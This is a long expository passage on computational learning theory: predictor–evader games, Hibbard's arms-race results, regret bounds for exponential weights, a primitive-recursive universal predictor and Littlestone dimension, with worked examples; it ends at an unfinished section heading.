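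Rummens and Cuypers later distinguished prediction by an observer outside the universe from "embedded" prediction by one within it. The avoider cannot defeat an outside observer whose calculations she cannot duplicate, but she can defeat an embedded predictor if she has the information and time to work out what he predicts.

### Learning every sequence that meets a time limit

Legg's Lemma 6.2 deals with the one-sided case, in which a program generates a fixed sequence and only the predictor simulates anything. For any computable increasing function f, such as f(n) = 2ⁿ, a single predictor learns every sequence for which some program writes the nth bit in fewer than f(n) steps, for all n from some point on.

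After seeing n bits, this predictor runs every program of length n or less for f(n + 1) steps. It keeps the programs that have output at least n + 1 bits, the first n of which match the sequence. It then takes the first of these programs, in an order that puts shorter programs first, and predicts the next bit from that program's output. If no program fits, it predicts 1.

The program that generates the sequence eventually qualifies and then remains qualified. A program earlier in the order can cause an error only by matching every bit so far and getting the next one wrong, after which it no longer matches. Only finitely many programs come earlier, so the predictor makes finitely many errors.

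The predictor in Lemma 4.2 had to store the number h to determine when to stop waiting for silent programs. Here the time limit f determines that instead, so for any given f the predictor's code has a fixed length, however complex the sequence is. If only longer predictors can learn a sequence, every program that generates it must exceed f again and again. Some higher computable limit will still cover that sequence, but the predictor for that limit needs longer code.

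### The same method against an opponent that reacts

An evader's bits depend on the predictor's guesses. The predictor knows those guesses, so it can feed them to every candidate evader and compare the results with the bits it has seen. Hibbard uses this to prove that, for every computable increasing function f, some predictor p_f learns to predict every evader that runs within the bound f, and some evader e_f learns to evade every predictor that runs within f (Proposition 1).

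In both of his papers, Hibbard measured an evader's running time by the number of steps it takes to produce its nth bit. But an evader may be fast when all the guesses have been 0 and slow otherwise, so this number depends on the opponent. Alexander and Hibbard correct this by defining a program's running time t(n) as the largest number of steps it takes on any input of n bits. There are 2ⁿ such inputs and the program halts on all of them, so the maximum exists. A program runs within f if t(n) < f(n) for every n from some point on.

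Their proof also makes the errors easier to count. List all programs as T₁, T₂, T₃, …. After n rounds, the predictor has made the guesses y₁…yₙ and considers only the first n programs. It keeps a program if

- the program halts within f(n) steps on the input y₁…yₙ, and
- in each earlier round, the program either failed to halt within that round's limit or gave the bit that the evader actually emitted.

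The predictor then guesses the output of the first program it has kept, or 0 if it has kept none.

Suppose the evader is program number 1,000 on the list and meets the time limit from round 500 on. After 1,000 rounds, the predictor always considers the evader's program and never excludes it. From then on, only the 999 earlier programs can cause errors, each at most once, because a wrong bit given within the time limit excludes a program for good. So the predictor makes at most 1,000 + 999 = 1,999 errors, however the evader reacts to its guesses.

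We build e_f by swapping the roles. The evader runs the candidate predictors on the bits it has emitted, finds the first one whose guesses match its opponent's so far, computes that candidate's next guess, and emits the opposite bit. The same count limits how many rounds the evader loses.

Both p_f and e_f can exist, even though each is supposed to win, because p_f only has to beat evaders that run within f, and e_f isn't one of them. For large n, at least two of the first n programs run forever on their input, and e_f spends f(n) steps on each before giving up, so it takes more than f(n) steps in total. So does p_f. Proposition 1 doesn't determine which one wins when they play each other.

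But we can always build a predictor that beats e_f. The running time of e_f is computable, so some computable function g grows faster, and p_g learns e_f. Another evader then beats p_g in the same way, and this continues forever. Hibbard describes the game as a "computational resources arms race", because a side that can simulate every possible opponent always wins. This agrees with Lewis and Richardson's account, in which at most one side can finish simulating the other.

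### What the winner would have to spend

Hibbard compares these time limits with the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe can have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ elementary operations in its history. For n above 400, 2ⁿ is larger than that, so on this estimate no program that has ever run in this universe could have taken more than 2ⁿ steps to generate the nth bit of a sequence. He concludes that, for practical purposes, Lemma 6.2 provides the universal predictor that seemed impossible.

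Nobody could run this predictor, as he also points out. After 400 bits, Legg's version has to run about 2⁴⁰¹ programs for 2⁴⁰¹ steps each, or about 10²⁴¹ steps for one guess. Alexander and Hibbard's version considers only 400 programs, but running each for 2⁴⁰⁰ steps still takes about 10¹²³ steps. Their version also ignores a program until the number of rounds reaches the program's position on the list, and a 100-bit program could be as far down the list as number 10³⁰.

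The guarantee is also weaker in a finite universe. If the universe is limited to 10¹²⁰ operations, no game can last more than 10¹²⁰ rounds, and a predictor that will make only finitely many errors could still be wrong in every one of them.

Hibbard leaves open whether an efficient predictor, one we could run in this universe, can learn every sequence that the universe can generate. The diagonal construction seems to settle most of this question. Generating each bit of a predictor's diagonal sequence takes one run of the predictor and one bit flip. If we can run the predictor, we can almost certainly generate a sequence on which it is always wrong. The exception would be a predictor that already uses nearly all the available computing resources.

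### Opponents with finitely many states

Since the universe seems to hold only a finite amount of information, Hibbard also proves the theorem for finite-state machines. In each round, a finite-state evader reads the predictor's previous guess, moves to its next state and emits a bit. A table specifies the next state and the bit for each combination of current state and previous guess. With m states, the table has 2m entries, and each entry has 2m possible values because there are m possible next states and two possible bits. There are therefore (2m)²ᵐ possible tables, which is 4 for one state, 256 for two, 46,656 for three and about 10²⁶ for ten.

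The predictor starts with a list of all these machines and simulates each one on the predictor's actual guesses. In every round it guesses the output of the first machine still on the list. When it sees the evader's bit, it deletes every machine that output a different bit.

There are four possible evaders with one state: one always emits 0, one always emits 1, one copies the predictor's previous guess, and one emits the opposite of that guess. Suppose the predictor lists them in that order and faces the fourth. In the first round, the previous guess counts as 0.

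| Round | Previous guess | Always 0 | Always 1 | Copy | Contradict | Guess | Evader's bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | deleted | 1 | deleted | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | deleted | 1 | deleted | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | deleted | deleted | deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | deleted | deleted | deleted | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The predictor is wrong in rounds 1 and 3 and right in every later round. If the evader had been the one that copies, the predictor would have guessed 0 and the evader would have emitted 0 in every round, so the predictor would have won them all without identifying which machine it was playing.

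Every error deletes at least one machine, and the true one always survives, so the predictor makes at most 3 errors against one-state evaders and at most 255 against two-state evaders. It can do much better by following the majority of the machines still on its list. Each error then deletes at least half of them, so the predictor makes at most 8 errors against the 256 two-state machines and at most 86 against the 10²⁶ ten-state machines.

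The predictor still has to simulate every machine on the list. A two-state evader has one bit of memory. To beat all such evaders, the predictor tracks 256 machines, each in one of two states or deleted, which takes about 400 bits. For ten-state evaders, which need four bits each, the same method takes more than 10²⁶ bits. Other methods may need less memory, but this proof relies on an advantage that large.

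### An intelligence measure based on the game

Hibbard proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by the evaders it can beat. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had earlier defined intelligence as average performance over all computable environments, with more weight on those with short programs. Hibbard objected that this definition gives hardly any credit for success in complex environments, which are usually harder, and that it counts rewards from the first step, before the agent has had time to learn.

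His alternative sorts evaders into levels by running time. The time limits come from the primitive recursive functions, which a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. The limit f_m(k) is the largest value that any of the first m functions in a list of these functions takes on any number up to k. A predictor's score is the highest m for which it learns every evader that runs within f_m.

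Any predictor whose running time stays below some primitive recursive function has a finite score, because a simple evader that contradicts it appears at some level. But for every level, there is a predictor of this kind that reaches it. In the finite-state version, the score is a pair (m, t), where m is the largest number such that the predictor learns every evader with up to m states, and t is the round after which it makes no more errors against any of them. The predictor in the table scores (1, 3). It doesn't reach m = 2 because the evader that emits 0, 1, 0, 1, … empties the predictor's list, and the predictor then guesses 0 forever.

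The programs' scores depend on the arbitrary order of the functions in the list. Alexander and Hibbard therefore look for better measures of growth, and show that real numbers can't provide one. Suppose a scale has no upper limit and scores one function higher than another whenever the first eventually stays above the second. We can then pick functions f₀, f₁, f₂, … such that fₙ scores above n. The function g(n) = f₀(n) + f₁(n) + … + fₙ(n) eventually stays above each of them, so its score would have to exceed every whole number, which no real number does. Alexander and Hibbard suggest using ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity.

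No program can compute the original measure, even though every predictor it applies to is computable. Alexander and Hibbard prove this by showing that such a program would solve the halting problem. Let A be the predictor that always guesses 1. Its score is finite, because it never learns the evader that always emits 0. Let B be a predictor of the simulating kind with a higher score. For any program M, build a third predictor that runs M for n steps in round n. It guesses 1 as long as M hasn't halted and uses B's method once it has. (B's method has to take account of the guesses actually made, including the early 1s, or it might not recognise an evader that reacted to them.)

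If M never halts, the new predictor behaves exactly like A and gets the same score. If M halts, the new predictor uses B's method in all but finitely many rounds and gets a higher score than A. A program that could determine which of two predictors has the higher score would therefore also determine whether M halts, and no program can do that for every M.

### Players that may run forever

Brand and Dowe compare Hibbard's game, in which players must always return a bit, with one in which they need not. When both programs must halt, neither role has an advantage and there is no equilibrium, because either side can prepare for nearly everything the other might play. In the second game, a program plays 1 by halting and accepting its input, and 0 by rejecting its input or running forever. Both players then learn who won the round.

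In this game the predictor has a strategy that beats every evader. It goes through a list of all programs, T₀, T₁, T₂, …, and imitates each one until that program makes an error. If the program it is imitating runs forever, so does the predictor. If the evader's program is T₅₀, the predictor loses at most 50 rounds, because it either settles on an earlier program that behaves the same way or reaches T₅₀ after 50 errors and matches the evader in every later round.

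The evader can't use this method in reverse. The predictor can copy a program that runs forever just by running it. But to contradict that program, the evader would have to halt and accept exactly when the program never does, which requires knowing that the program will never stop, and no program can determine this in every case. Hibbard's game was symmetric because flipping a bit is easy, but here a program can't always flip its opponent's bit.

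This also explains why the diagonal construction doesn't defeat the strategy. The predictor's diagonal sequence exists, but no evader in this game can produce it. If we change the rules so that running forever counts as 1 for the evader and still as 0 for the predictor, the evader can contradict the predictor and lose only finitely many rounds. In both versions, the winner is the side whose programs can express the strategy it needs, not the side with more computing power.

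We couldn't play this game in practice, because a referee would never know when to give up on a program and record a 0. The theorem is about which strategies exist, and it doesn't give a real predictor a way to beat a slow opponent.

Brand and Dowe also find a case where randomness helps a predictor do something no deterministic program can. In this case, the evader emits a sequence fixed in advance, and running forever counts as 1 for the evader and 0 for the predictor. The predictor then needs information about which of the evader's future computations will never stop.

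The predictor can learn which computations halt from the bits it has played. To settle three future rounds, it uses one round to run all three computations and plays 1 once two of them have halted. If fewer than two halt, it runs forever, which counts as 0. In the next round it can see which bit it played, so it knows whether at least two computations halt. If they do, it tests in the same way whether all three halt. Otherwise, it tests whether at least one does. Once it knows the exact number, it runs the computations until that many have halted, and the rest must run forever. Two rounds therefore settle three bits. In general, m rounds settle 2ᵐ − 1 bits, so ten rounds settle 1,023, and the share of rounds used for these tests can shrink towards zero.

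However, the predictor sees only who won, so it needs to know the evader's bit before it can work out its own, and it has to guess a few bits to get started. If it guesses by flipping coins and tries each possible evader again and again, it eventually guesses right, and with probability 1 its share of wins tends to 1. A deterministic predictor can't do this, because for any such predictor some sequence contains, in every round, the opposite of the bit it plays after losing all the rounds before. The predictor loses every round against that sequence, which Brand and Dowe call its "red herring sequence".

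The term comes from Dowe's earlier work on what he called the elusive model paradox. In its first version, each number in a sequence is one more than the best prediction from the numbers before it. Anyone who discovers this rule will add one to their prediction, but that changes the best prediction, so the next number is one higher again. The paradox goes away if no program can always compute the best prediction, and Dowe intended it as another way to prove that the halting problem is undecidable. Solomonoff independently discussed variants of both ideas. They treated the sequence as a fixed opponent, and Brand and Dowe restored the two players of Scriven's argument.

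### Where extra computation stops helping

Proposition 1 requires a large computational advantage, because the winner must be able to simulate a growing list of opponents, each up to its full time limit. The proof does not show that a predictor only twice as fast as the evader has an edge. Extra speed also doesn't help a player that uses it badly. A predictor that always guesses 1 loses to an evader that always emits 0, however fast the predictor's hardware is. Hibbard offered software experiments with players that used lookup tables as evidence that the arms race also occurs with modest resources.

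A computational advantage does not help against a predictor that flips a fair coin in each round, because no program can compute the next flip. Hibbard accepts this for truly random choices, but not for a pseudo-random generator, which is a program and so loses to an opponent with enough computing power.

The intelligence measure gives the coin no credit for this. A predictor that flips coins never learns to predict even an evader that always emits 0, so by Hibbard's criterion it would fail at the lowest level. *Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, which Hibbard co-wrote with Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and others, concludes that the matching-pennies test is "useless for stochastic agents and environments".

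## The view that a predictor should randomise and be judged by regret

No evader can make a fair coin err on more than half the rounds on average, but the coin also errs on half of them against an evader that always emits 0. A predictor can avoid most of those errors by changing the coin's bias as the game goes on. Over 10,000 rounds, a method derived below averages about 30 errors against an evader that always emits 0, and at most 5,059 against any evader. The fair coin averages 5,000 in both cases.

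On this view, no learner can do well on every sequence, but a learner can do almost as well on every sequence as the best rule in a reference class chosen beforehand. Regret here is the learner's expected number of errors minus that of the best rule on the same sequence, even if the evader would have emitted different bits against that rule.

The idea comes from three mathematicians. David Blackwell (1956) studied games that give the player a list of numbers in each round, and worked out when the player can force the running average of those lists towards a target set. If the list records the player's regret relative to each rule, the target is the set of lists with no positive entry. James Hannan (1957) showed that a player in a repeated game can bring its average loss down to that of the best fixed action in hindsight. His player adds random noise to each action's past total and picks the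 action that then looks best. Thomas Cover studied how to predict bits, in a paper that later authors usually date to 1965 but that Stanford's *Publications of Thomas M. Cover* lists under September 1966.

### Why the predictor has to randomise

A deterministic predictor makes T errors in the first T rounds of its diagonal sequence. The rules "always 0" and "always 1" make T errors between them, because exactly one of them is wrong in each round. The better rule therefore makes at most T/2 errors, so the predictor's regret is at least T/2. This holds for every deterministic predictor, however much computation it uses. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice* (2023) credits Cover with the general result that a learner needs randomness to keep its regret low relative to any class of two or more functions. If the class has only one function, the learner can copy it.

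Some ways of randomising also fail. A natural one is to guess 1 with probability equal to the proportion of 1s so far, which Sridharan lists among the strategies that fail. Suppose the evader emits 3,000 0s and then 6,000 1s. The rule "always 1" makes 3,000 errors. The predictor makes almost none during the 0s, but it then adjusts too slowly, and its expected number of errors during the 1s is about 3,000 × ln 3, or 3,296. If both runs are ten times longer, the regret is also about ten times larger, so the regret per round does not shrink towards zero.

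Rakhlin and Sridharan (2016) point out in *A Tutorial on Online Supervised Learning with Applications to Node Classification* that every predictor has an expected error count of T/2 when averaged over all 2ᵀ binary sequences of length T. Averaging over all sequences is the same as predicting fair coin flips, where any guess is wrong half the time. A predictor that makes fewer errors on some sequences must therefore make more on others. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) concludes that a useful guarantee needs an assumption about either the data or the class of rules the predictor is compared with. Without one, a predictor can do no better than give both bits equal probability in every round.

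### Which error profiles are possible

Cover found exactly how a predictor can trade fewer errors on some sequences for more on others. Let Φ(x) be the number of errors we are willing to accept on the binary sequence x of length T, and suppose that changing one bit of x never changes Φ(x) by more than 1. Then some randomised predictor has exactly Φ(x) expected errors on every sequence x if and only if the average of Φ over all sequences is T/2. If the average is higher, some predictor has at most Φ(x) expected errors on every x.

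We have already seen that the average can't be lower than T/2. To show that T/2 is enough, we need a predictor. After the bits x₁…xₜ, let A be the average of Φ over all possible continuations. Let A₀ and A₁ be the averages if the next bit is 0 or 1, so that A = (A₀ + A₁)/2. The predictor guesses 1 with probability

q = 1/2 + (A₀ − A₁)/2.

A₀ and A₁ differ by at most 1, so q lies between 0 and 1. If the next bit is 1, the chance of an error is 1 − q, which equals 1/2 + (A₁ − A). If it is 0, the chance is q, which equals 1/2 + (A₀ − A). In both cases, the chance of an error is one half plus the change in A. Over the whole game, A moves from the average of Φ, which is T/2, to Φ(x). The expected number of errors is therefore T/2 + Φ(x) − T/2 = Φ(x). Rakhlin and Li (2015), in *Mathematics of Machine Learning*, give an equivalent proof that works backwards from the last round.

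Suppose we want to do nearly as well as the better of "always 0" and "always 1" in a game of three rounds. The better rule makes no errors on 000 and 111 and one error on each of the other six sequences, which averages 0.75. Φ has to average 1.5, so it must allow 0.75 errors more than the better rule makes. The formula then gives the following error chances for the sequences that start with 1. The sequences that start with 0 are mirror images.

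| Sequence | Chance of error, rounds 1 to 3 | Expected errors | Better rule's errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 111 | 1/2, 1/4, 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 110 | 1/2, 1/4, 1 | 1.75 | 1 |
| 101 | 1/2, 3/4, 1/2 | 1.75 | 1 |
| 100 | 1/2, 3/4, 1/2 | 1.75 | 1 |

The regret is 0.75 on every sequence, and no predictor can guarantee less, because the average regret over all sequences is the same for every predictor. In a longer game of T rounds, the smallest regret a predictor can guarantee relative to these two rules is about 0.4√T, or 40 errors in 10,000 rounds. If 30% of those 10,000 bits turn out to be 1s, the predictor makes about 3,040 errors on average. This holds for any order of the 1s, and the predictor doesn't need to be given the percentage in advance.

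Averaging Φ over all continuations would take far too long when many rounds remain. Rakhlin and Sridharan describe a shortcut. In each round, the predictor draws one continuation by coin flips, computes Φ for that continuation with a 0 and with a 1 in the current round, and uses the difference in place of A₀ − A₁. The predictor's expected number of errors stays the same. The coin flips are part of the predictor's calculation, and the method doesn't assume that the evader's future bits are random.

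### Exponential weights

For a reference class of N rules, the standard method keeps a weight for each rule, starting at 1. Each time a rule errs, the learner multiplies that rule's weight by e^(−η), where η is a small positive number called the learning rate. A rule that has made L errors therefore has weight e^(−ηL), and the rules with the fewest errors have the most weight. The learner guesses 1 with probability equal to the share of the total weight held by rules guessing 1, so its chance of an error is the share held by rules that guess wrong.

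To bound the regret, we follow the total weight W, which starts at N. If the learner's chance of an error in some round is m, then a fraction m of the weight shrinks by the factor e^(−η), and W is multiplied by

1 − m + m·e^(−η) ≤ e^(−ηm + η²/8).

The inequality is a case of Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound for quantities that lie between 0 and 1. Let L be the sum of the learner's error chances over T rounds, which is its expected number of errors. Multiplying the bounds for all rounds gives W ≤ N·e^(−ηL + η²T/8). But W is at least the weight of the best rule, e^(−ηL\*), where L\* is the number of errors that rule makes. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

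L − L\* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

A small η makes the first term large, because the learner is slow to abandon bad rules. A large η makes the second term large, because the learner overreacts to recent errors. The best choice is η = √(8 ln N / T), which makes the two terms equal and gives

L − L\* ≤ √((T/2) ln N).

For T = 10,000 rounds and N = 100 rules, ln N is about 4.6 and the bound is √(5,000 × 4.6), or about 152 errors. The learning rate is 0.061, so each error reduces a rule's weight by about 6%, and a rule with 100 fewer errors than another has more than 400 times its weight. If the best rule makes 2,000 errors, the learner's expected number of errors is at most 2,152. With a million rules, the bound rises only to 263, because it depends on the logarithm of N.

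The proof doesn't depend on where the bits come from. An evader may know the rules, the learning rate, the current weights and all past guesses, as long as it can't see the coin flip that decides the next guess. The number of errors varies around its expected value, with a standard deviation of at most 50 over 10,000 rounds.

The figures at the start of this section come from exponential weights with two rules, "always 0" and "always 1", for which the regret bound is 59 errors over 10,000 rounds. The better rule makes at most 5,000 errors in those rounds, so the learner's expected number of errors is at most 5,059 against any evader. If the evader always emits 0, the weight of "always 1" shrinks every round. After 100 rounds the learner has about a 9% chance of guessing 1, and its expected errors over the whole game total about 30.

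A class of N rules can be so demanding that no learner improves on this bound by much. To see this, we choose each rule's guesses in advance by flipping a fair coin for every round, and then let the evader flip coins too. Every learner expects T/2 errors. Each rule also makes about T/2 errors, with a standard deviation of √T/2, but the luckiest of many rules does better. For large N, the best rule is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations below the average, so the learner's regret is about

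√(2 ln N) × √T/2 = √((T/2) ln N),

the same as the upper bound. With only 100 rules, the best one is about 2.5 standard deviations below the average, which is 125 errors in 10,000 rounds. If the average regret over coin-flip sequences is 125, some particular sequence must produce at least that much. Exponential weights guarantee 152, so a better method could save 27 errors at most on such a class. Extra computation can't reduce the 125.

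*On prediction of individual sequences* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 1999) extends this reasoning to any class of rules that guess from the round number alone. The smallest regret a learner can guarantee relative to such a class depends on how well the best rule in the class fits a sequence of coin flips. The same quantity made 0.75 the right allowance in the three-round game.

### How large the class of rules can be

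Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, proves that no computable learner can keep its regret low relative to the class of all computable predictors, even though each extra rule adds little regret. For every computable probabilistic predictor, there is a computable sequence on which its expected number of errors in the first T rounds is at least T/3, for every T, while another computable predictor makes no errors.

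As in Legg's argument about randomised predictors, a program estimates the predictor's probabilities and outputs the bit that looks less likely. Leshem's estimates are accurate only to within 1/6, so the predictor's chance of error on each bit is at least 1/3. A second predictor makes no errors because it runs the same program and copies its output, so the first predictor's regret grows in proportion to T.

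The class therefore has to be smaller. Feder, Merhav and Gutman (1992), in *Universal Prediction of Individual Sequences*, used predictors with finitely many states. They showed that an efficient scheme based on Lempel–Ziv data compression matches, in the long run, the error rate of the best finite-state predictor for the sequence. Leshem uses a much larger class, the primitive recursive predictors.

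The primitive recursive functions are the smallest class that contains the constant 0, the function that adds 1, and the functions that return one of their inputs, and that is closed under two operations. One is composition, which feeds the output of some functions into another. The other is primitive recursion, which defines f from two functions g and h already in the class:

f(x, 0) = g(x), and f(x, n + 1) = h(x, n, f(x, n)).

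Addition, for example, is defined by x + 0 = x and x + (n + 1) = (x + n) + 1, and repeated addition gives multiplication. To compute f(x, n) we apply h exactly n times, so the calculation always ends. A program can therefore list all primitive recursive functions and run any of them without running forever, which it can't do for the computable functions as a whole.

Leshem lists all forecasters whose probabilities are ratios of primitive recursive functions, numbers them from 0, and combines them by exponential weights. Only finitely many take part in any round. Forecaster e joins after 2ᵉ − 1 rounds, with a starting weight of 1/((e + 1)(e + 2)), and these weights add up to 1 over the whole list. Until a forecaster joins, the method treats it as if it had made the same predictions as the learner, so its late arrival doesn't put it at a disadvantage. The learning rate falls as the game goes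 on, which removes the need to know T in advance. For every sequence, the learner's regret relative to forecaster e is at most

2ᵉ + C√T(1 + log(e + 2)),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the sequence, on e or on T.

The term 2ᵉ covers the rounds before forecaster e joins. Forecaster 20 joins after 1,048,575 rounds, and in the worst case it would have been right in all of them while the learner was wrong. With e = 20, the more detailed version of the bound limits regret to 1,048,575 + 6.6√T. After 2 million rounds, the learner could have been wrong in 53% of them even if forecaster 20 was right, or would have been right, in every one, so the guarantee is still almost worthless. After 100 million rounds, the allowed regret is about 1.1% of the rounds.

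<br>

The proof also works with other schedules. If one new forecaster joined in every round, the learner would wait only 20 rounds for forecaster 20, but by round 1,000,000 it would have to run a million forecasters instead of 20. No schedule helps much with forecasters far down the list, and under Leshem's schedule, even forecaster 1,000 would join only after about 10³⁰¹ rounds.

The combined predictor is computable, but Leshem proves that it can't be primitive recursive. If it were, the program that generates a bad sequence for it would be primitive recursive too. A forecaster that copies this program would be on the list and would make no errors, while the combined predictor would make at least T/4 errors in expectation, which contradicts the bound. A learner that matches every primitive recursive forecaster in the long run therefore can't be primitive recursive.

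This gives the combination an advantage over any single member of the class, because a source built to defeat one member can be predicted by another. Suppose a source emits the opposite of a primitive recursive predictor P's guess with probability 0.9. P is wrong 90% of the time. The rule that reverses P's guesses is also primitive recursive and is wrong 10% of the time, so the combination's error rate also tends to 10%.

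The combined predictor also does well on ordinary random data. Its class includes Prediction by Partial Matching, a data compression method that estimates the next symbol from what followed the same recent symbols earlier. Dębowski and Steifer had proved that this method reaches the lowest possible error rate on typical sequences from any computable source that is stationary and ergodic, meaning roughly that its statistics don't change over time and can be estimated from one long sequence. Leshem shows that the method is primitive recursive, so the combined predictor reaches the same error rate. If odd rounds come from a source with a minimum error rate of 10% and even rounds from an independent one with 30%, the predictor's error rate tends to 20%, even though it isn't told about the alternation. The result holds for any primitive recursive schedule of switches among finitely many independent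 sources of this kind.

Leshem doesn't claim that anyone could run the full method, since a primitive recursive program may take longer than any realistic computer allows. The same construction works for smaller classes, such as programs with a fixed polynomial time limit, and the guarantee then covers only those programs.

### When every rule in the class does badly

Low regret is worth little if the best rule in the class is bad. *Falsifiable ⇒ Learnable* (Balduzzi, 2014) points out that regret measures what a forecaster loses by not knowing the future, but not what it loses by having a poor set of hypotheses. On the sequence 0101…, for example, "always 0" and "always 1" are each wrong half the time. A learner that compares itself only with those two rules can have no regret and still be wrong half the time, even though the sequence follows a simple pattern.

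Adding the two rules that alternate between 0 and 1 fixes this. One of the four rules then makes no errors, and exponential weights make at most 83 errors in expectation over 10,000 rounds. But a class can be very large and still miss a simple pattern. Leshem's example starts from the binary Champernowne sequence, which writes out the whole numbers in order (1, 10, 11, 100, …) without gaps, and flips each bit with a small probability, say 1%. Every finite-state predictor is wrong half the time on this sequence, because in the long run the next bit is 0 as often as 1 whatever state the predictor is in. A learner that matched the best finite-state predictor would therefore also be wrong half the time, while a rule that keeps count of the numbers would be wrong only 1% of the time.

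Adding rules without limit doesn't solve the problem. If the class contained all 2ᵀ sequences of length T, some rule in it would never be wrong, but the smallest regret that a learner could guarantee would be T/2, which a fair coin already achieves. Balduzzi connects this with Popper's idea that a theory has to rule something out. The more of the possible sequences a class fails to fit, the stronger the guarantee on the learner's regret. The guarantee depends on how ln N compares with T. With a million rules, regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 2.6% of the rounds, so a designer can include many guesses about what the pattern might be.

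The class can even be too large to list. Rakhlin and Sridharan consider a social network in which users arrive one at a time and the learner predicts which of two types each user is. Friends tend to be of the same type, so the class contains every labelling of the network in which few pairs of friends differ. When some links mark distrust instead of friendship, finding the labelling in the class that fits best can be computationally intractable, even when every user's type is known. The learner can still compete with that labelling by using a larger class that is easier to compute with. This increases the regret term, but it doesn't multiply the best labelling's errors.

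On some sequences, no choice of class would help. Leshem shows that if a computable predictor's long-run error rate is r, with r at most one half, we can compress the sequence to about H(r) bits per symbol, where H(r) = −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r). We only need to store the positions of the errors, because the predictor supplies the rest. With an error rate of 11%, for instance, we can compress the sequence to about half its length. So if a sequence can't be compressed at all, every computable rule is wrong at least half the time in the long run, and a learner that does no better has missed nothing a computable rule could have used.

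The objection is also weaker when the data come from an evader rather than an ordinary source. An evader that knows the learner's weights can always emit the bit the learner is less likely to predict, so the learner makes at least 5,000 errors in expectation over 10,000 rounds. With 100 rules in the class, the regret bound implies that every rule makes at least 4,848 errors on the same sequence. To keep the learner at chance, the evader must therefore avoid any pattern that would let one of the rules beat chance by more than 152 errors.

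## How the bounds change with the class, the adversary and the target

The regret bound for exponential weights grows with ln N, so it gives no guarantee for a class with infinitely many rules. Many natural classes are infinite, such as the rules of the form "it will rain if the humidity is at least a", which has a different rule for every number a. A learner can limit itself to one error on some infinite classes, but on others the evader can force an error in every round.

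To compare such classes, we need a version of the game in which the learner sees more than past bits. In each round, the evader shows a point x, such as today's humidity. The learner guesses the point's label, 0 or 1, and the evader then reveals it. A rule gives a label to every possible point. For now, the evader's labels must always match those of at least one rule in the class.

### The tree of forced errors

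Suppose the points and thresholds are the whole numbers from 1 to 8, and the rule with threshold a labels a point 1 if it is at least a and 0 otherwise. The evader shows the point 4 first. Label 1 leaves the thresholds 1 to 4, and label 0 leaves 5 to 8. The evader shows 2 next if the label was 1, and 6 if it was 0. Either label for that point leaves two thresholds, and a third point separates them. The evader can therefore contradict all three of the learner's predictions, and one threshold will still fit every label.

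We can draw the evader's plan as a tree, with a point at each node and one branch for each label. A class *shatters* the tree if, for every path from top to bottom, some rule in the class gives all the labels along that path. The Littlestone dimension of the class is the depth of the deepest complete tree it shatters. The eight thresholds have Littlestone dimension 3, because a tree of depth 4 has 16 paths and would need 16 different rules.

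Nick Littlestone proved in 1988 that the best deterministic learner makes exactly d errors in the worst case on a class of dimension d. *Agnostic Online Learning* (Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, 2009) sets out the proof. The evader forces d errors by going down a shattered tree of depth d and contradicting each guess. For each possible label, the optimal learner works out the dimension of the rules that would remain if that label were right, and it guesses the label with the larger dimension. The two dimensions can't both be d, because joining the two trees under the current point would then give a shattered tree of depth d + 1. Each error therefore lowers the dimension by at least one. Once it reaches 0, the remaining rules agree on every point and the learner makes no more errors.

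Randomising lets the learner avoid at most half of these errors. If the evader chooses its path down the tree by flipping coins, every learner will be wrong at half of the d points on average.

An infinite class can have a small dimension. For example, the class of all rules that give label 1 to a single real number and 0 to every other has dimension 1. A learner that guesses 0 until the first 1 appears makes at most one mistake, because that 1 reveals the rule.

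### Thresholds between 0 and 1

If the threshold can be any number between 0 and 1, the evader can keep halving the interval in which it may lie.

| Round | Point | Guess | Label | Threshold still possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | above 0.5, up to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | above 0.5, up to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 1 | 0 | above 0.625, up to 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.6875 | 1 | 0 | above 0.6875, up to 0.75 |

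The interval never becomes empty, so the evader can force an error in every round while some threshold makes none, and the Littlestone dimension is therefore infinite. If the learner randomises and hides its guesses, the evader can choose each label by a coin flip and keep the half of the interval consistent with that label. The learner then makes T/2 errors in expectation over T rounds.

The same class is easy to learn when the points come at random and a fixed threshold labels them. A learner can guess 0 for any point no larger than one already labelled 0, and 1 for all others. It errs only when a point with label 0 is larger than all earlier points with label 0. The kth point with label 0 is the largest of them so far with probability 1/k, so the expected number of errors over 10,000 rounds is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10,000, or about 9.8.

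For random points, the usual measure of a class is its VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of points to which the class can give every combination of labels. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because no threshold gives label 1 to a point and 0 to a larger one. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) uses thresholds to show how much the two dimensions can differ.

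On a grid of N points with N possible thresholds, the evader can force exactly log₂ N errors, rounded down. That is 9 for a thousand points and 19 for a million. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, credit this result to Maass and Turán and find the exact number for intervals, which have two endpoints; on 1,000 points it is 18. The natural method is to wait for the first point labelled 1 and then search for each endpoint separately. For about half of all grid sizes below 100,000, the evader can force one more error on this method than on the optimal learner. But on random data, the optimal learner makes more errors on average than the natural method.

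### When no rule is perfect

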